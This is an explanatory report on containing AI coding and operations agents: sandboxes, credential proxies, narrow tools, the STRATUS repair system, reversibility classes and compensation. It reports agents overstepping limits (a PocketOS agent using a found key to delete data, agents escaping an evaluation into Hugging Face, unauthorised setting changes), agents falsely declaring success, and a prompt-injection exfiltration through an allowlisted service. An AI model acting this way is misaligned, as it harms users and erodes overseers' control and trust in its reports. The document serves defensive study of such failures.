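The lightest sandboxes use features built into the operating system. The system stops a command, and any program it starts, from writing outside the project folder. This helps with commands such as `python3 setup.py`, because a user who sees one in an approval prompt can't tell much about what it will do.

Limits on reading are looser. Claude Code's sandbox allows reads, and Cursor's user guide page *Terminal* lists read access to the whole file system. An agent in either sandbox could still find a forgotten key in an unrelated folder, as the PocketOS agent did.

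The network limit makes such a key harder to use. Sandboxed programs reach the internet through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to a list of approved addresses (an allowlist) and refuses the rest. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, an agent could send out any private key it had read, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

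Railway isn't on Cursor's built-in allowlist, so the PocketOS agent's `curl` request would fail in Cursor's sandbox today unless the user had approved Railway's address or exempted `curl`.

Stronger isolation puts the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. The main difference is whether the agent shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in a shared kernel could let a program escape the isolation. The drawbacks below come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

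| Type of isolation | What separates the agent from the computer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules on files and network, with a shared kernel | Very little slowdown |
| Container | Its own view of files, programs and network, with a shared kernel | Little slowdown, more setup |
| gVisor | A layer that handles most requests to the kernel itself | None for pure calculation, but up to 10–200 times slower when a program opens and closes many files |
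| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Its own kernel | Starts in under an eighth of a second, but takes more work to set up |

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file-editing tools run directly on the computer, and so do MCP servers, the programs that give an agent extra tools. Anthropic therefore says the shell sandbox isn't enough on its own for unattended work.

Isolation also makes an agent harder for its owners to monitor. Companies asked why their security software couldn't see inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, which confines Claude but also blocks the security software. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

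Anthropic reports that the standard components held up across its products and that the weak part was a network filter it had written itself. Isolation can also fail on a larger scale. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the independent evaluator METR.

### Keeping the key outside

A credential proxy lets an agent use a service without holding the key. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the address, adds the key and forwards the request. ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, demonstrates this with a small wiki. The agent's container has no wiki token, and the logs show the proxy adding one just before the wiki accepts the request.

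When the web version of Claude Code works with a code repository, the agent inside the sandbox has a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the agent's request, for example to confirm that it is pushing code only to the branch chosen for the task, and then attaches the user's real GitHub token.

Such proxies take some work to set up. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add a key, and the developer has to install a special certificate in the sandbox to allow this. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly.

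A proxy stops an agent from copying a key or carrying it into another task, but the agent can still use the key. If a proxy attached a full-access token to every request for Railway, an agent could delete a volume without seeing the token. Someone still has to limit the token's permissions, as PocketOS needed to, or have the proxy check the contents of each request as well as its address.

### One task from start to finish

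Suppose a hotel company asks an agent to let guests enter a loyalty number when they book. The agent runs in a sandbox that can write only to the project folder and has no database password.

The agent first edits the booking form and the code behind it, which it can do without asking for permission because the files are in the project folder. Codex keeps the folder's `.git` directory read-only, so sandboxed commands can't change the record of earlier versions, and the developer can compare the new code with the old.

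Next, the agent runs `npm install` to add a package that catches mistyped numbers. What happens then depends on the product. Codex on the developer's own computer has no network access by default, so it stops and asks for approval. Cursor's built-in allowlist includes the npm registry, so the download can go ahead. Codex's cloud version installs packages in a setup phase, which has network access and any secrets the setup needs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the service then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. If the agent finds halfway through that it needs another package, the developer has to add it to the setup and start again, or allow network access.

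A package from an allowlisted source can still contain malicious code. The sandbox confines that code during installation and testing, but once the company publishes the new booking form, the package runs on the live system, outside the sandbox.

Finally, the live database needs a column for the loyalty number. The agent can't connect to the database, but its developers gave it a tool called `propose_column`, which accepts a table, a column name and a data type. The tool runs outside the sandbox and holds the password. It checks that the table exists, tries the change on a copy, and sends the result to an engineer. If the engineer approves, the tool writes and runs the database command itself. The agent might choose the wrong data type, but nothing it can enter will make this tool delete a table.

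### Isolating the computer and restricting the tools

Now suppose the developers had given the agent `run_sql` instead, a tool that passes any command to the live database. The sandbox still stops the agent from reading the password or writing outside its folder, but the agent can delete every booking with one tool call.

Isolating the computer limits what the agent can do by accident or by improvising, such as using a key it happens to find, while restricting the tools limits what it can do through access that somebody gave it on purpose. An agent that manages live systems needs some deliberately granted access, so which tools it is given probably matters more than the type of sandbox.

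Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork's local MCP servers inside the virtual machine, but some had to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer, which they couldn't do from there. Anthropic moved the servers out and now treats them like any other software a user installs, leaving administrators to decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs, but it doesn't limit what a database tool running outside it can do.

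Codex always asks for approval when a tool is labeled as destructive. The label comes with the tool, so this partial safeguard depends on the tool's developer having labeled the tool accurately.

Even narrow tools can be dangerous in combination, and Amazon's Greenlight tries to catch such combinations in advance. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes a control system that keeps a record of the session, so that it blocks outside messages after the agent reads a confidential file. The core of the system makes each decision in a few microseconds, but Tallam leaves a full trial on a live agent benchmark to later work.

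### How far prompts fall

Developers of coding agents promote sandboxes partly because they reduce interruptions. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It did not say how many users or what period the figure covered. Anthropic's staff may also have had better-configured sandboxes than most customers do.

Cursor published a lower figure in February 2026, reporting that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. About a third of requests in Cursor ran in the sandbox at the time. If a developer used to get 50 prompts a day, an 84% cut would leave eight and a 40% cut would leave 30. But the two companies may have counted different things, and people who use a sandbox may give their agents different work from people who don't.

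Later figures from Cursor reflect both the sandbox and other checks. Its Auto-review mode, introduced in June 2026, first runs any command on the user's list of exceptions. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* explains that other commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier judges the rest. Cursor's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it sees and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. It adds that some large customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

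The 40% figure counts actions, while the 7% figure counts chats. If 40% of actions are blocked independently, a chat with five actions has a 92% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.6⁵). The drop to 7% is probably large for those customers, even if the agent gets around some blocks without interrupting the user. But Cursor picked the customers, and these numbers don't show how much of the gain came from the sandbox.

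None of the three companies appears to have published how often users switch the sandbox off. OpenAI (2026) logs how often the network limit blocks its own employees' agents or prompts for approval, and uses the logs to adjust its settings, but its account gives no totals. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, but this is a poor proxy for how often users switch the sandbox off, because some of those sessions run in containers, as Anthropic recommends. Docker, whose software runs containers, starts Cursor without approval prompts by default inside its own sandbox. So a developer who sees no prompts may be better protected than one who answers them on an ordinary laptop.

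### How exceptions reconnect the agent

Isolation erodes mainly because useful work often requires access that the sandbox blocks. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent that only edits text files can stay fully isolated, but one that installs packages, tests against a shared database and checks a live server's logs needs three exceptions, two of which may give it access to systems that other people depend on.

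Cursor built its sandbox partly to avoid this sort of exception. Users had been listing commands that could run without approval, and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* observes that even `find`, normally used to search for files, gave agents more power than intended. But when a command fails in the sandbox, Cursor offers to skip it, run it without restrictions, or add it to the allowlist so that it always runs without restrictions. A developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to choose the allowlist, but no clear occasion to remove the command later.

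Network exceptions also tend to allow more access than the task requires. In Codex, a developer who needs one package can turn on network access with one line of configuration. The agent's commands can then reach the whole internet unless the developer also turns on a separate filter, which is off by default. Without that filter, the agent can connect to any online service for which it finds a key.

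An allowlist limits which addresses a sandboxed agent can reach, but each entry allows everything the address offers. Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's online service, so that address was on its allowlist. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents through the service to someone else's account. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company now treats an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" and has changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the session's own token.

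Cursor's built-in allowlist has nearly 100 entries, mostly for downloading software. One covers every address ending in `googleapis.com`, which Google also uses for the services that control its cloud. An agent limited to this list couldn't reach Railway, but with a Google key that had enough permissions, it could probably delete a database hosted on Google Cloud.

Some users consider the separation a fault. One complained on Cursor's forum that the new sandbox features had "drifted into" their workspace and stopped agents from working on a remote server, and linked to a bug report about lost database connections. If that server was live, the sandbox was working as intended, but the user still had work to do, and the quickest fix in such a case is often to turn the sandbox off.

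Better protection can encourage companies to grant more access. In the same account of its sandboxes, which Willison linked to on 30 May 2026, Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. Anthropic says safer models and better safeguards have made failures less likely, but acknowledges that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

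Companies can enforce sandboxing centrally instead of leaving the decision to a developer in a hurry. OpenAI lets its own staff run Codex only in read-only mode or with writes confined to the workspace, and employees can't override these limits. Codex can connect to expected network addresses, but a few are blocked and unfamiliar ones need approval. NVIDIA recommends much the same combination. Anthropic lets companies enforce Claude Code's shell sandbox centrally, but a shared container setup is effectively optional unless the company also prevents people from running Claude Code outside it.

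Someone also has to check that the sandbox is on. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's sandbox may "fall back silently" inside a container that lacks the features it needs, leaving the agent with less protection even though the settings look right. OpenAI provides a command that runs other commands under Codex's sandbox, so a developer can try a harmless write outside the project folder and see whether the sandbox blocks it.

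Sandbox exceptions do less harm when they allow specific actions instead of a whole program. OpenAI's engineers use `kubectl`, a command for managing groups of servers, and their agents sometimes need it to find faults. The company lets Codex run the read-only subcommands `get`, `describe` and `logs` outside the sandbox without asking. An exception for all of `kubectl` would also have let Codex run `kubectl delete` without asking.

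## STRATUS: a repair agent whose changes can be undone

Some agents have to change live systems because their job is to repair them. When a cloud service fails at 2 a.m., an agent can read the logs and propose a fix within minutes, but the engineer who has to approve it may be asleep. Outages are therefore the strongest case for letting an agent act directly. STRATUS, a research system from 2025, repairs cloud services without human approval and undoes the repairs that fail.

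### What waiting costs

Suppose an online shop loses $500 a minute during an outage. If its agent has a repair ready but the engineer on call takes 12 minutes to wake up, read the proposal and approve it, the wait costs the shop $6,000.

Now suppose that one repair in ten makes matters worse, at an average cost of $40,000, and that the engineer would stop 60% of those. Approval then saves an average of $2,400 per outage (0.1 × 0.6 × $40,000), which is less than the wait costs. The shop is better off without approval unless the engineer can answer within 4.8 minutes. If a reliable undo cuts the cost of a bad repair to $5,000, approval saves only $300, and the engineer would have to answer within 36 seconds.

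The result reverses when a repair can cause permanent damage. If one repair in 200 also destroys $3 million worth of data that can't be restored, stopping 60% of these destructive repairs saves another $9,000 per outage. The shop should then let the agent make reversible changes immediately but have it wait before making any others.

These numbers are invented, but agents do work fast enough for the wait to matter. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested agents on broken applications. The agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes.

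### The no-regression rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for services that run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. The system has four agents. The detection agent watches for failures and the diagnosis agent looks for the cause, but neither can change anything. The mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. An ordinary program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

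The rule that a failed repair must not leave the service worse than before is called Transactional No-Regression. It depends on a score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy servers

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and its score. The mitigation agent then runs its commands. If the score is no higher afterwards, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Since no attempt can end with a higher score than it started with, neither can a series of attempts.

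In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while part of the service is switched off, then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade stays. In another, a faulty version of the software raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. The intermediate scores that Chen and colleagues call "hidden" are hidden only from the other agents. Customers would notice a service at 30, and the rule doesn't limit this temporary damage, only the damage that remains after a repair.

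The score also doesn't reflect anything that nobody monitors. If a repair deleted last year's invoices, it might not trigger an alert, and then the deletion wouldn't be undone.

### What the rule assumes

The rule holds only if one agent at a time can change the system. STRATUS enforces this with a lock, so the mitigation and undo agents never run together. But the lock doesn't stop anyone else from making changes. Several engineers may be working on the same service during a real outage, and if one of them fixes a setting after the agent has changed it, the undo could overwrite the fix.

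Undo also has to restore the earlier state exactly. STRATUS records each change on a stack, along with the previous state of whatever it changed, and undoes the latest change first. This suits Kubernetes, where engineers describe the state they want and the software produces it, so supplying the old description usually restores the old state. STRATUS is meant to refuse any action it can't undo, or to replace it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that perfect undo is hard for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems. In an experiment in *Agent System Operations* (2026), later repair could likewise correct a system's state but not remove an irreversible side effect.

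Finally, each attempt is limited to 20 commands. When the researchers tried limits from three to 30, success levelled off after about 15. The limit therefore reflects how many commands a repair needs rather than how much damage 20 commands can do, and even one command can shut down a whole service.

### One failed repair

The paper's appendix follows STRATUS as it repairs a demonstration hotel-booking application. The researchers had redeployed the application without its storage classes, the settings that specify what kind of disk Kubernetes gives each database, so the databases couldn't start.

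The mitigation agent first concluded that the problem was the connection to Consul, a directory that helps the application's parts find one another. It wrote a plan but declared the job finished without changing anything. The system then sent 117 test requests, all of which failed. The agent then found that a storage class was missing and created one with the right name. But the new class specified disks from Amazon's cloud, which the test system couldn't supply, so this attempt also failed.

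Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the disk source of an existing storage class, so creating the correct class under the same name would have produced an error while the wrong one was still there. The undo agent deleted the wrong class and found nothing else to reverse.

For the next attempt, the mitigation agent received a written summary of the first. Undo had reversed the first attempt's changes to the system, but the summary still contained the mistaken diagnosis that Consul was at fault, so the agent restarted Consul, which was healthy. The agent then listed the existing storage classes, saw that they used local disks, and created all six missing ones the same way. Some databases were still waiting for disks when it finished, but after a five-minute pause all 117 requests succeeded. The paper lists a time of 839 seconds and a cost of $6.70 for this problem.

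Under the formal rule, the wrong storage class might have stayed, since it probably did not raise the severity score. In practice, STRATUS undoes any attempt that fails its health checks, a stricter rule that was more useful in this case.

The health checks were also incomplete, because they only confirmed that requests succeeded. The repair gave the databases newly created disks, and a real hotel would need its existing bookings, which would presumably still be on the old ones.

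### The test with undo removed

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which create failures in running cloud applications for an agent to repair. Using GPT-4o, now an old model, STRATUS solved 69.2% of the repair problems in AIOpsLab, against 46.2% for the next best agent, and 50% in ITBench, against 9.2%. On AIOpsLab it took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for the next best agent, and cost about four times as much.

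The researchers then removed parts of the system:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless the agent could start again from a clean state. Undo also saved time. Without it, the agent took longer, averaging 1,222 seconds. Undo made the agent both safer and better at its job, which is unusual for a measure that separates an agent from live infrastructure.

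Undo made no difference on ITBench, because eight of its problems went away when the agent restarted the affected programs. The benchmark's fault injector didn't recognise a restarted program and stopped interfering with it. Chen and colleagues admit that restarting might not fix a real fault, such as a wrong setting, which would still be there afterwards. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) add in *SREGym* that a simple restart loop could "solve" the same eight problems without fixing anything. The evidence for undo from this test therefore comes from only 13 problems.

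STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times on more than 30%. These retries strengthen the argument against requiring an engineer to approve each attempt. In the invented outage, six attempts with a 12-minute wait for approval before each would add 72 minutes and $36,000. The waits would be shorter if the engineer were already awake.

### Newer systems

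Clark and colleagues, several of whom also worked on STRATUS, built a harder benchmark of 90 problems and ran STRATUS on it with a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, more than any other agent they tested, which they credit to undo and retry. But Claude Code, with the same model, repaired 75.6%. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, such as programs that briefly crashed and recovered, STRATUS's repair rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was 76.3%.

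A general coding agent can match or beat STRATUS's repair rate without its undo system. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undo, because the two agents differ in many other ways. The drop may have happened because unrelated disturbances made STRATUS's health checks fail, which led it to undo good repairs. The benchmark also measures whether repairs worked but not how much damage failed ones left behind, and the no-regression rule is mainly meant to limit that damage.

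In tests without added disturbances, STRATUS repaired 61.5% of the failures it misdiagnosed, though it made about twice as many attempts on them as on failures it diagnosed correctly. An engineer who rejected every repair that came with a wrong diagnosis would have blocked many that worked.

In *Incident-Arena*, from autumn 2026, Fu and colleagues apply stricter checks. They keep traffic running after the repair, restart the affected service, and fail any agent that changed something outside its task. The best setup, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. Across all ten setups, agents failed 1,948 of 3,000 trials, often for more than one reason:

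- In 782 failures, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger of the fault.
- In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still performing too badly.
- In 448, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change.

A no-regression rule would miss many of these, because a fix that disappears at the next restart and an unauthorised change that causes no alerts can both look fine when the agent compares scores. Even among the 1,638 trials in which the agent made every necessary change, only 59% passed, partly because some agents kept adjusting settings they had already fixed.

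Longer or more specialised work is even harder. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), where faults overlap and keep arriving, the best score was 41.3 out of 100. Fu and colleagues also cite a benchmark of live database repairs in which human administrators safely fixed 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. For databases, at least, waiting for a person may still be worth the money.

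### What Microsoft and AWS allow

Microsoft and AWS both sell repair agents, with quite different limits.

| | STRATUS | Azure SRE Agent (Microsoft) | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change | Nobody | An administrator in Review mode, nobody in Autonomous mode | An operator, every time |
| What it can change | Whatever it can undo | Anything Azure's command-line tool can, within the agent's permissions | Only actions on AWS's list |
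| Deleting resources | Only if recoverable | Possible if permissions allow | Refused, even with approval |

In July 2025, Microsoft required a user's approval for any action the agent took on their behalf. Its current guide to run modes calls Review the default and recommends it for production incidents, but Microsoft sets new incident response plans to Autonomous unless the customer chooses otherwise.

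Even Review mode covers only changes to Azure's infrastructure. The agent can send emails or post messages without asking, unless the customer adds separate controls. An administrator can make approval harder to avoid by giving the agent read-only permissions. Microsoft says an agent that lacks permission for a change must ask an administrator to authorise it, even in Autonomous mode.

AWS's agent mostly investigated at first, and in December 2025 AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026, the agent gained the ability to change customers' systems. Takayama, an engineer writing for the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, tried this that week and described it in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (2026). Takayama found that the permissions AWS supplies for the agent cover nearly everything except identity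 and account management. But after an operator approves a change, the agent receives a temporary credential that works only for that operation, whereas PocketOS's domain token was not limited by action.

Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. In one test, the agent worked out which firewall rule was missing but couldn't restore it, because the action wasn't on AWS's narrow list. A person still had to make the simple, correct repair by hand. In the other test, the agent asked to add a missing network route, he approved, and the application recovered.

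AWS has since let the agent take more actions on outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty, according to a November entry in its *Document history*, which now calls the product AWS Ops Agent. On 2 December 2026, AWS added guidance on running a repair plan one stage at a time and rolling back the changes. The entries since August don't mention any exception to operator approval, even though AWS announced Greenlight, its product for agents that act without that approval, on 1 December.

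### Have customers moved to autonomy?

Neither company appears to have published how many customers let its agent make repairs unattended. AWS's approval rule prevents customers from allowing unattended changes to their AWS resources. Microsoft encourages customers to move gradually from Review to Autonomous, but that doesn't show whether they have done so.

The vendors' performance figures are also inconclusive. AWS says preview customers reported resolving incidents up to 75% faster and investigating them 80% faster. The 75% figure is a best case, and the preview ended in March 2026, five months before the agent could change AWS resources. If the figures are right, they suggest companies can save a lot of time through faster diagnosis while people still make the repairs.

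Evidence from other companies is similarly weak. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that every report of such agents in production came from the operator that had built the agent, with no independent replication. The best long-term evidence, cited in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), comes from Narya, an older and much narrower system that predicts failures and takes a limited set of preventive actions. Its operators followed it in production for 15 months. Neither *SREGym* nor *Incident-Arena* tested the Microsoft or AWS agent.

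Microsoft suggests watching an agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of repair that staff consistently approve. That is a short trial for detecting rare failures. If a service needs a certain repair twice a week, four weeks provide eight examples, and a repair that goes wrong one time in ten would still succeed all eight times 43% of the time. The chance of seeing only successes would drop below 5% after 29 repairs, which would take more than three months.

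## Which agent actions can be undone in practice

STRATUS can repair cloud services on its own because it is meant to avoid any change it can't undo. Agents that send emails, make payments or change access rights also need to know which actions can be undone, across a much wider range. They can't infer this from the tools they are permitted to use. For example, a shop may let its agent correct a customer's address and email the customer, but the shop can undo only the correction.

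### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes by what it would take to reverse a successful use of each.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Saving a version of code in Git | Act, then notify | 31 |
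| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Changing rows in a database | Never act alone | 115 |

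An agent can restore an earlier state exactly (R1) only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log entry showing that a price used to be $40 meets only the first of these conditions.

Some of the labels make sense only if you know how the tool works. Changing database rows is labeled R4 because the tool commits the change before it returns, so the database's rollback command can no longer undo it. Creating a table is labeled R2 because deleting the table can leave a trace in the database's internal records.

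Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are in R4, but the share of agents' actual actions that fall in R4 may differ. The classes also don't account for severity. A refundable payment of $1 million is easier to reverse than an email with a spelling mistake, but far more dangerous.

### Why one tool can belong to several classes

A tool's class depends on the inputs the agent gives it. For example, a file-editing tool with a preview option can either display an edit without making it or overwrite the file. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its most far-reaching use, then add rules that lower the class for narrowly described inputs. If no rule matches, the higher class applies. A tool that isn't in the registry counts as R4.

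These rules are easy to get wrong. A database command that starts with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. The AI model that helped review the labels suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it missed an option that saves the results to a file.

Sometimes an action's inputs don't determine whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text from a rich-text editor. An agent would use the same command to close the tab in each case.

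### Saving the earlier state first

A company can move some actions into R1 by saving what the agent is about to change. Suppose an agent tries to overwrite a private price list. The control software copies the file, confirms that the copy exists, and then allows the edit. If the copy fails, the edit keeps its original class and may need approval. The company also has to specify how to restore the copy and how long to keep it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents a control system that saves the state before destructive actions.

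A backup can restore only what someone saved. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, reverting a local file doesn't retract a release. If customers have already downloaded the wrong price list, restoring the file corrects the shop's records, but the customers still have the wrong prices.

Saving the earlier state also removed very few approval prompts in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Of 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file, only 15 met the conditions for a private, restorable change. All 15 simulated restorations worked, but only one of the 15 cases came from a run without an attack.

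### What the guard caught

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes as a safeguard by applying them to 2,158 recorded agent runs, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model long since superseded. In 949 of the runs, the agent read material containing instructions hidden by an attacker. The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of these.

The guard tracks the session and, once an agent has read any data, treats every action that could send data out as irreversible unless the company has approved the destination. It would have requested approval for the responsible action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requests approval whenever a tool writes something.

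The other 11 cases all depend on whether fetching a web page counts as reading. This is in question because an agent can leak a password by requesting an address that contains it. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reads, the guard also caught 18.

Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have produced 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simpler rule. That is a small increase for the extra coverage, but both totals are high. The guard would have paused more than one in five of the agent's actions to request approval. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request.

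The guard's result is also a count of prompts rather than prevented attacks. If people refused dangerous actions as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's experiment (13.6%), they would stop about four of the 29. They might do better if the prompt told them the action was irreversible, but nobody tested this.

### Disagreement over the labels

Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels with an AI model's help and rated 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were higher. The ratings agreed fairly well at the extremes, but of the 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable (R1), Sufi put only one in that class. The guard doesn't add an approval prompt for R1 tools, so his ratings would have required approval for the other 30.

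Much of the disagreement is about who might see a change and who could reverse it. For example, editing a shared task may automatically email everyone assigned to it. The registry does not count these incidental notifications, but a stricter reviewer could treat each one as a disclosure that nobody can take back.

Tool developers can also attach their own hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When the researchers translated these hints into classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different class from the one in the registry. In 61 of those cases, the difference determined whether the agent had to ask. Developers can't use these hints to mark an action as compensable, so the hints couldn't match any R2 label.

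Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge these limits and don't claim that the labels are accurate overall, that recovery generally works, or that the guard reduces harm in real deployments. Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the AI model's suggestions in batches, so his review isn't an independent check. The classes are therefore more useful as questions for a company to ask about its own tools than as a finished list of safe tools.

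### How undo can erase later work

Restoring a perfect copy of an earlier state can still be a mistake. Suppose an agent damages a shop's price table at 9 a.m. and someone restores the whole database at noon. This corrects the prices but erases three hours of orders.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem on a small scale. An agent edited a file, and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both the agent's mistake and the person's work. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. A check that only compares the result with the starting point would report success.

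In Git, an agent committed some code, and a colleague then made another commit on top of it. The usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk.

The simplest protection is to check whether anything has changed since the agent acted and, if so, leave the decision to a person. A merge can remove the agent's edit and keep later ones by comparing the file saved before the agent acted, the agent's version and the current version. In tests, this worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but not when they were on the same line. For a database row, the undo command can apply only if the row still holds the value the agent wrote. The tests made all changes one after another, so they don't show what happens when someone edits a file during the undo.

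Undo commands also fail outside the laboratory. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) cites a user of the coding agent Aider who ran `/undo` to remove a bad edit and also lost their own changes, which they had not committed to Git. The revert command in Kilo Code, another coding agent, removed the main agent's edits but left those made by helper agents that the main agent had started.

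### Compensation, step by step

A refund offsets a single wrong charge, but many jobs have several steps. Software engineers have long handled these with a "saga", in which every step has a matching action that offsets it. If a step fails, the program offsets the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent handles the sale of a $200 lamp. It reserves the last one in stock, charges the customer's card and emails a confirmation. It then tries to book a courier, but no courier serves the address, so the agent sends a correction, refunds the payment and releases the lamp.

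| Completed step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the lamp | Release it | Another shopper saw "sold out" and bought one elsewhere |
| Charge $200 | Refund $200 | The customer waits days for the money, and the shop may lose the card fee |
| Email a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer has read the first email and may have acted on it |

The shop's accounts balance again, but not everything is back as it was. *AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three general weaknesses of compensation. Others can see an action's effects until the compensation runs, some effects can't be compensated for, and the result is only equivalent to the original state. Even that equivalence isn't certain, because the compensating action may itself be wrong.

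The best remedy for the email is to send it last. Heisterberg and colleagues built a system that holds back such messages until everything else has succeeded. They tested it on a trip-booking program by making each outside service fail in turn. Ordinary compensation code cancelled the bookings but could not recall an email the program had already sent. When the researchers shut the program down partway through, the compensation code stopped too and cancelled nothing. Their system keeps its records and recovery software outside the program, and it left no unwanted effects in any test. It added about a thousandth of a second per call.

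These tests used imitation services and a program that followed a fixed sequence. The method also works only for steps that can wait. An agent can postpone a confirmation email, but not an email asking a supplier for a price, because it needs the answer to continue.

AI agents make compensation harder because they choose their steps as they go, so nobody can write the reverse sequence in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a log of the agent's steps. Each tool's description can name the tool that reverses it, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`. When an action fails, a separate program first retries it or looks for an alternative. If neither works, the program goes back through the log and reverses each completed step.

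In one of their tests, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking failed by design, so the agent had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed in all three runs, even with instructions on how to recover. With the log-based system, it succeeded in two of three runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none of three on GPT-5.4, which was supposed to reason better. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that the method isn't reliable yet.

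Perera and colleagues also assume that a tool has no side effects if the system can't find a way to reverse it. This is the opposite of Waghmare and Sufi's default and is dangerous for live systems. A tool that permanently deletes a database can't be reversed, so the program would treat it as harmless and skip it during recovery.

In both systems, recovery mainly starts when something fails. A payment to the wrong person raises no error, and neither did the deletion at PocketOS. Perera and colleagues let users describe mistakes of this kind for a language model to check for, but recovery then depends on the model detecting them.

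Compensation gets harder still when several parties are involved. Tallam notes that reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with other agents that work on the same records. An agent may also pass a task to another company's agent, which may lack the information needed to cancel it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes attaching the compensating action to the permission the second agent receives.

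### What 50 agent systems do

Compensation is common in research and almost absent from the products people use. Hapuarachchi searched for public evidence about recovery in 12 research systems and 38 practical ones, made up of 26 coding agents and 12 platforms for long-running agents. For each system he graded eight recovery methods from L0 to L4:

- L0: the search found nothing.
- L1: documentation describes the method.
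- L2: an example, test or tutorial demonstrates it.
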